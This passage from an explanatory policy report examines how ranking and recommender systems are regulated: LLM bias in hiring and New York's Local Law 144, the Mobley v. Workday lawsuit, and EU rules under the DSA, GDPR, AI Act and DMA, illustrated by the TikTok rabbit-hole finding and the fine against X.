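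The direction of bias is not consistent. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions not to discriminate removed bias in a test with little context but failed once they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of women and Black candidates. Suppressing the model's internal signals for race and sex reduced the gap to under 2.5%, but an employer that rents a commercial model can't do this. All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may favour different groups. Employers would need to test their own combination of model, prompt and job type, and retest whenever one of these changes.

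Human review is not much of a safeguard either. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates with advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose candidates of different races equally often. When the AI strongly favoured one race, they followed its advice up to 90% of the time. This undermines Local Law 144's distinction between tools that carry the most weight in a decision and tools that only advise, because a recruiter who believes the score is a minor factor may be following it almost every time.

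### Mobley v. Workday

Local Law 144 makes the employer responsible for the audit and gives the vendor no duties. A federal lawsuit in California is testing whether a vendor can itself be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. Mobley says more than 100 of his applications to employers that use Workday's screening software were rejected, one of them at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

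Workday denies discriminating and says that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated on purpose. But she let Mobley argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed the job of rejecting applicants to its software. In May 2025 Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 2020. Workday had told the court that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period, so the group could be very large.

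That order was preliminary. It did not decide whether the software discriminates, and Workday can ask the court to break up the group once both sides have gathered evidence. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal data that New York applicants could not get from a published summary. It can also address forms of discrimination that the city left out. For example, an employer could audit the same software every year under Local Law 144 without reporting any figures about age.

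## Recommender systems under European Union law: transparency, choice and data protection

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers recommender systems on nearly all online platforms, from shopping sites to social networks. It requires platforms to disclose how they rank, and the largest ones must also offer users a choice of how items are ranked, look for harm and give researchers data. Unlike New York's law, which covers one kind of ranking and requires one statistic, the DSA requires no fairness statistic. The largest services, which the DSA calls "very large" platforms and search engines, are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises them and can fine them.

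### Four duties

Article 27 requires a platform to set out the main parameters of its recommender in its terms and conditions, in plain language. The platform must name the most important criteria and give reasons for their relative importance. If it offers several versions of the recommender, users must be able to switch between them at any time, in the place where the recommendations appear. The platform does not have to publish numerical weights, and even those would not reveal which criteria most affect the order, as the GRE scores in the ranking of computer science departments showed. The required disclosures cover the recommender's general method, so a musician whose songs reach nobody could not learn why from them.

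Article 38 applies only to very large services, which must offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommenders. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests or behaviour. An option without it helps protect privacy and gives users a choice, but it may do little for diversity. Draft guidelines from the EDPB (2025), the board of Europe's national data protection authorities, give the example of a shop that lists its bestsellers first. That ranking needs no personal data, but it draws more attention to products that are already popular.

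Articles 34 and 35 require very large services to assess the "systemic risks" of their design every year and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The risks include harm to mental well-being, public debate and fundamental rights, among them privacy, non-discrimination and media pluralism. The law therefore covers fairness and diversity as things a platform might damage. The platform makes the first assessment and chooses what to measure.

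Article 40 of the DSA lets qualified researchers get data that are already public on a platform and lets vetted researchers apply for internal data. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act* describes the procedures for these applications, which date from July 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), officials were still meeting platforms in May 2026 to help launch the first requests, more than two years after the DSA became fully applicable.

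| Articles | Who must comply | Goal served directly | What remains indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27: main parameters | Nearly all platforms | Transparency of method | Fairness, diversity |
| 38: option without profiling | Very large services | Privacy, user choice | Diversity, exposure for creators |
| 34 and 35: risks | Very large services | Accountability, safety | Fairness and diversity, through non-discrimination and media pluralism |
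| 40: research access | Very large services | Transparency of data and outcome, for researchers | Everything researchers might find |

Nothing in the table gives a creator a right to a share of exposure or a reader a right to a varied list.

### TikTok and the repeated video

On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the duties on risk because of its "For You" feed. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social network's engagement-based recommender. A rabbit hole is a feed that keeps narrowing towards one kind of content.

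The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The alleged harm comes from repetition. Hundreds of videos in a row about what somebody eats in a day may be harmful even if a single one is not, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. Investigators deliberately examined only videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, so the case concerns the order of the feed, not what TikTok should delete.

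A simplified example shows how such a feed can narrow. Suppose 10% of the videos a user sees are about dieting, and the user watches each of them twice as long as other videos. If each topic's share of the feed equals its share of viewing time in the previous round, dieting rises to 18%, then 31%, 47% and 64%. The user then taps "not interested", and the feed halves the topic's share to 32%. If the user still watches these videos twice as long and viewing time still sets the shares, dieting is back at 48% after one round and 65% after two.

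TikTok's real system is far more complicated, but the Commission alleges a similar pattern. Officials told reporters that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that "not interested" stops working after a while. According to the press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), this happens because the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of a user's choice to see less of something.

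#### What TikTok allegedly failed to assess

TikTok's 2025 risk report accepts that repeatedly viewing similar content, which it calls "Concentrated Content", may harm people even when each video complies with the rules. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, finds that TikTok grouped this risk with extended use, social comparison and other risks, and rated the category as a whole medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. The report contains little about what the feed shows someone after a first video on a theme, such as how often similar videos follow or whether they become more extreme.

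TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which is meant to break up runs of similar videos, but the report does not disclose how much repetition dispersion allows. To support the medium rating, TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that break no rules, so the number of removals would be the same whether a user saw one dieting video or fifty. Isola adds that TikTok measures its user controls by how many people adopt them, not by whether they work.

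TikTok may have better evidence internally. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had excluded a control group of about 10% of users from design changes meant to counter repeated harmful content. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide, and US senators have demanded answers about the case. A company also needs a control group to find out whether a safeguard works. TikTok could presumably have compared the longest runs of similar videos in the two groups and published the result.

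#### How strong is the case?

During its two-and-a-half-year investigation, the Commission obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. This is probably enough to establish what TikTok's feed recommends. It is less clear how the Commission established that repetition damaged anyone's health, since people who already feel low may seek out sad videos. The testing methods are secret so that platforms can't adapt their systems to pass. Outsiders cannot yet assess the evidence, although TikTok can inspect it.

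TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresent how its platform works, according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. It also said it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see. The company can now reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, which represents national regulators. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

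The changes it wants go further into a recommender's design than anything in New York's law. TikTok would stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on what users explicitly ask for, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. A proposed law on children's use of social media, the KIDS Act, would also stop platforms from relying solely on engagement when recommending content to children.

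Recommending videos without using viewing time would benefit users' privacy as well as their well-being, because TikTok would need less data about their behaviour. Dispersion has the opposite effect on privacy. To break up a run of videos about depression, TikTok has to label the videos and record who has seen them, and that record could reveal a user's state of mind.

Relying on stated preferences may also narrow the range of political views in a feed. In a Twitter study by Milli and colleagues (2025), *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced angry and hostile political content, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers by showing people fewer opposing views. TikTok could therefore use stated preferences to satisfy the Commission on body image and still show its users a narrower range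 of opinion.

### X: a fine over access

Commission officials said they did not really need the exact algorithm to test TikTok. Independent researchers need data about what a platform shows people, and the first fine under the DSA was partly for withholding data.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for three breaches. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes two of them, a paid "blue checkmark" that deceived users and an archive of advertisements too opaque and unreliable for researchers to use. The third was obstructing researchers who wanted public data. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, X set restrictive conditions, delayed reviewing applications, imposed tight quotas and blocked scraping (the automatic copying of public pages).

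Under the decision, other platforms also cannot use prices to restrict research, turn researchers away because of where they work or live, or use contracts to ban scraping. The Commission also rejected X's narrow reading of "systemic risk", which gives researchers more freedom in the questions they ask.

X then proposed a plan with faster screening, free data and new contract terms. An outside auditor will check the changes, and X must carry out any recommendations in full. The European Board for Digital Services found the proposed changes only partly adequate and the audit measures insufficient, as CDE Almería's *La Comisión acepta el plan de acción de X* reports. The Commission accepted the plan a month later, in July 2026. The US government has announced it will join the effort to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

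None of the three breaches concerned how X ranks posts. Public data can reveal which posts spread, but not what the recommender showed each user or what it left out. Researchers need internal data to study that, and only the vetted route provides it.

### What published code lets outsiders check

X has also published parts of its recommendation code, which the DSA does not require. In the version that Twitter released in 2023, a model predicted how likely a user was to react to a post in various ways. The score was a weighted sum of these predictions:

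$$\text{score}=\sum_{a} w_a\,\Pr(\text{user takes action } a).$$

Twitter published the weights as well. A like counted 0.5, a reply 13.5, and negative feedback, such as muting the author, −74. The table applies three of the weights to two invented posts.

| Reaction | Weight | Chance for post A | Chance for post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 3% |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0% | 0.2% |
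| **Score** | | **0.185** | **0.277** |

Post B ranks first although fewer people like it and some dislike it enough to mute its author. If the chance of negative feedback doubled to 0.4%, its score would fall to 0.129 and Post A would rank first. Anyone could do this arithmetic and object that the formula rewards posts that start arguments. The calculation needs far more detail than Article 27 requires platforms to disclose.

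But outsiders could not check the predictions, because Twitter did not release the trained model or its training data. They also could not confirm that the live service ran the published code. People who read the code found labels for posts by Elon Musk, the platform's owner, and by Democrats and Republicans. Twitter's engineers said the labels were used only to gather statistics, and removed them. Outsiders could not tell from the code fragment alone whether that was true, but a record of what users saw might have shown it.

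In January 2026 X published code for a new recommender built on the same technology as Grok, the language model from its sister company xAI. The new model learns directly from users' histories and has almost no hand-written features, so its code contains fewer rules to read. That release also left out the values of the weights. The Commission extended its investigation of X the same month to cover the switch. As with Netflix's ranker, more of the system's behaviour now depends on learned parameters, so testing its output becomes more useful than reading its source code.

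### An equal choice of feeds

The TikTok case depends on whether a user's choice has any effect. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) addressed the same question for Article 38 of the DSA in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The GDPR is the EU's general data protection law.

The final guidelines, adopted in September 2026, advise platforms to present the options equally, avoid nudging people towards the profiled one, and respect their choice. While the option without profiling is active, the platform should not keep collecting and processing data to profile that user. Otherwise the company could keep the profile up to date in case the user switched back. Under the draft, platforms may profile people who switch several times a day only while the profiled feed is on.

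The draft also barred very large services from using profiling unless a user had chosen it. This would make a big difference, since most people keep the default settings.

Meta objected that neither the DSA nor the GDPR requires equal presentation of the options or bans profiling while the non-profiling option is active. Article 38 of the DSA does not mention either rule, but the EDPB derives both from general principles in the GDPR, such as collecting no more data than necessary. Companies also argued that a strict reading would threaten innovation, while civil society groups wanted more caution about large-scale personalisation. In response to the 33 submissions, the EDPB (2026) acknowledged that not all recommender systems pose risks, but it kept the rule against profiling. Its guidelines interpret the law but do not bind the courts, so a judge may have to settle the dispute with Meta.

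### Who chooses a feed without profiling, and what do they get?

The DSA does not require platforms to publish how many people use the option without profiling, so there is no good public measure of its success. The best evidence on the effects of such feeds comes from experiments with chronological feeds, which show the newest posts first. These experiments are only a rough guide, because a feed without profiling does not have to be chronological.

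In the largest experiment, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved consenting American users of Facebook and Instagram to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 election, with more than 20,000 participants on each platform. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* reports that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Their political attitudes did not change significantly.

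Without profiling, the Facebook feed became more politically varied but less reliable, so these results don't show that such feeds are better or worse overall. People may have spent less time on the platform because they found the feed dull, in which case few would choose it, or because they had previously been spending more time there than they wanted.

How varied a feed appears also depends on what one counts. Bandy and Diakopoulos (2021), in *More Accounts, Fewer Links*, used automated accounts to compare Twitter's two timelines. The algorithmic timeline showed posts from more accounts than the chronological one but far fewer links to outside websites. A news publisher would therefore prefer the chronological timeline, even though a researcher counting sources would prefer the algorithmic one.

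Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed users more emotional posts hostile to political opponents than a chronological feed did, and that users did not prefer the political posts it selected. These findings give some support for offering an alternative. However, all three studies examined American platforms before Article 38 took effect, and none let people choose between equally presented options.

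### When a recommendation counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions, for example when the person explicitly consents, but the person can then normally ask for human review and contest the decision.

Under the board's draft guidelines, showing someone particular content may sometimes be such a decision. Recommending a music playlist would rarely qualify, but the draft gives recommenders for housing and jobs as examples because they can have serious and lasting effects on a person's life.

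For job seekers, this could fill a gap that Article 27 leaves open. If the recommender's choice counts as a decision, the platform must give meaningful information about the logic involved and explain the likely consequences. People could also challenge a particular result, but they would have to know that it existed, which was also the difficulty with Meta's housing ads.

The board relies partly on a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, which held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a ranking of applicants might count as an automated decision when a recruiter follows it closely, even if the recruiter makes the final choice. By contrast, New York's law applies only if the score outweighs other criteria or is used to overrule them.

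Meta argued that the board had misapplied Article 22 to the ordinary operation of recommenders. The objection has some force for feeds that make billions of choices a day, since no company could review them all by hand, but less for a site that recommends jobs, where the company might be able to handle every request for a review.

### Where privacy gets in the way of checking

European law makes it hard to measure whether a recommender treats ethnic or religious groups differently. The GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and health, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Inferred data can also fall into these categories, even when the inference is wrong. A European audit that inferred race from surnames and postcodes, as LinkedIn did, would therefore need a legal basis for each inference. Sex is not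 a special category, so LinkedIn's re-ranking by gender would raise fewer problems.

The DSA is stricter still about advertising. Article 26 bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses special categories of personal data, even with the user's consent. The draft gives the example of a company that infers someone's religion from visits to places of worship and uses it to select an ad. The ban has no exception for making ad delivery more even, so a European version of Meta's Variance Reduction System would be legally risky, even though that system keeps race out of people's profiles.

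Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, exceptionally allows the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to use special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be insufficient. It must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending this exception to other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that use them as well as those that build them.

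The limit to high-risk systems matters because few recommenders are on the list. It includes software that targets job advertisements or filters applications, but not feeds of music, news or videos. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommenders that very large social media platforms use for user-generated content, but the final law left them out. Under that proposal, TikTok would have had to meet the AI Act's requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight, and could also have used the exception to test its feed for ethnic bias. Under the 2024 text, a video platform needs another legal ground for such a test, such as users' consent. LinkedIn's voluntary survey in the United States, which 6% of members answered, suggests that few users might agree.

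Privacy protections also limit research on which feed users choose. In its draft, the board told platforms not to keep a history of a user's choices between feeds. This protects users, since a record of switching could reveal something about them, but it also prevents anyone from studying how many users try the non-profiled feed and return to the profiled one within a week. A platform could still publish daily totals, with noise added if necessary, to show how many people use the non-profiled feed.

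The board decided to treat research access under Article 40 separately and has not yet issued guidance on it. Until it does, a platform that doesn't want to hand over data can cite privacy, and researchers will find it hard to tell when that reason is valid.

### Fair ranking for businesses

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) protects businesses that depend on dominant platforms to reach customers. It applies to companies, such as Google and Amazon, that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" for particular services. Article 6(5) prohibits a gatekeeper from favouring its own products and services over similar ones from other companies in its rankings, and requires it to rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions. This rule resembles the neutrality that Stoyanovich and colleagues listed as a goal in 2016 and later dropped.

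The rule does not require equal exposure, or exposure in proportion to merit. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) compares recommenders with an independent adviser who considers only the user's interests. It identifies fifteen other objectives that could lead a platform to depart from that standard, including commissions, advertising and keeping people on the service. The DMA restricts some of the effects of these objectives but does not regulate the power to recommend as such.

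Suppose a shopping site is choosing which of two kettles to list first. A visitor has a 10% chance of buying kettle A, which earns the site €1 in commission, and an 8% chance of buying kettle B, which earns it €2. An adviser would suggest A, but a site that maximises its income will promote B, which brings in an average of €0.16 per visitor rather than €0.10. The ban on self-preferencing does not cover this case because neither kettle is the site's own. The requirement of fair conditions might cover it, but a seller who drops to second place cannot tell whether the reason was relevance, payment or something else. Franck and Peitz see this gap between what outsiders observe and what the platform intended as a central difficulty for regulators.

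The DMA is also meant to help rival search engines produce better rankings. Article 6(11) requires Google to give them data on rankings, searches, clicks and views, after anonymising the personal data of the people who searched. Talus (2026), who chairs the data protection board, commented in May 2026 on the Commission's plan for this data sharing. Removing the searcher's identity leaves other people's personal data in place, so the GDPR still applies to that data. For example, if someone searches for a neighbour's name together with the name of an illness, hiding who searched does not protect the neighbour.

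One remedy would be to withhold rare searches, which are the most likely to identify somebody. But small search engines have the least data of their own on these searches, so withholding them would deprive Google's rivals of the data they most need. Talus asked the Commission to monitor how the measures work in practice, and warned that they might not be enough to make data anonymous in other settings.
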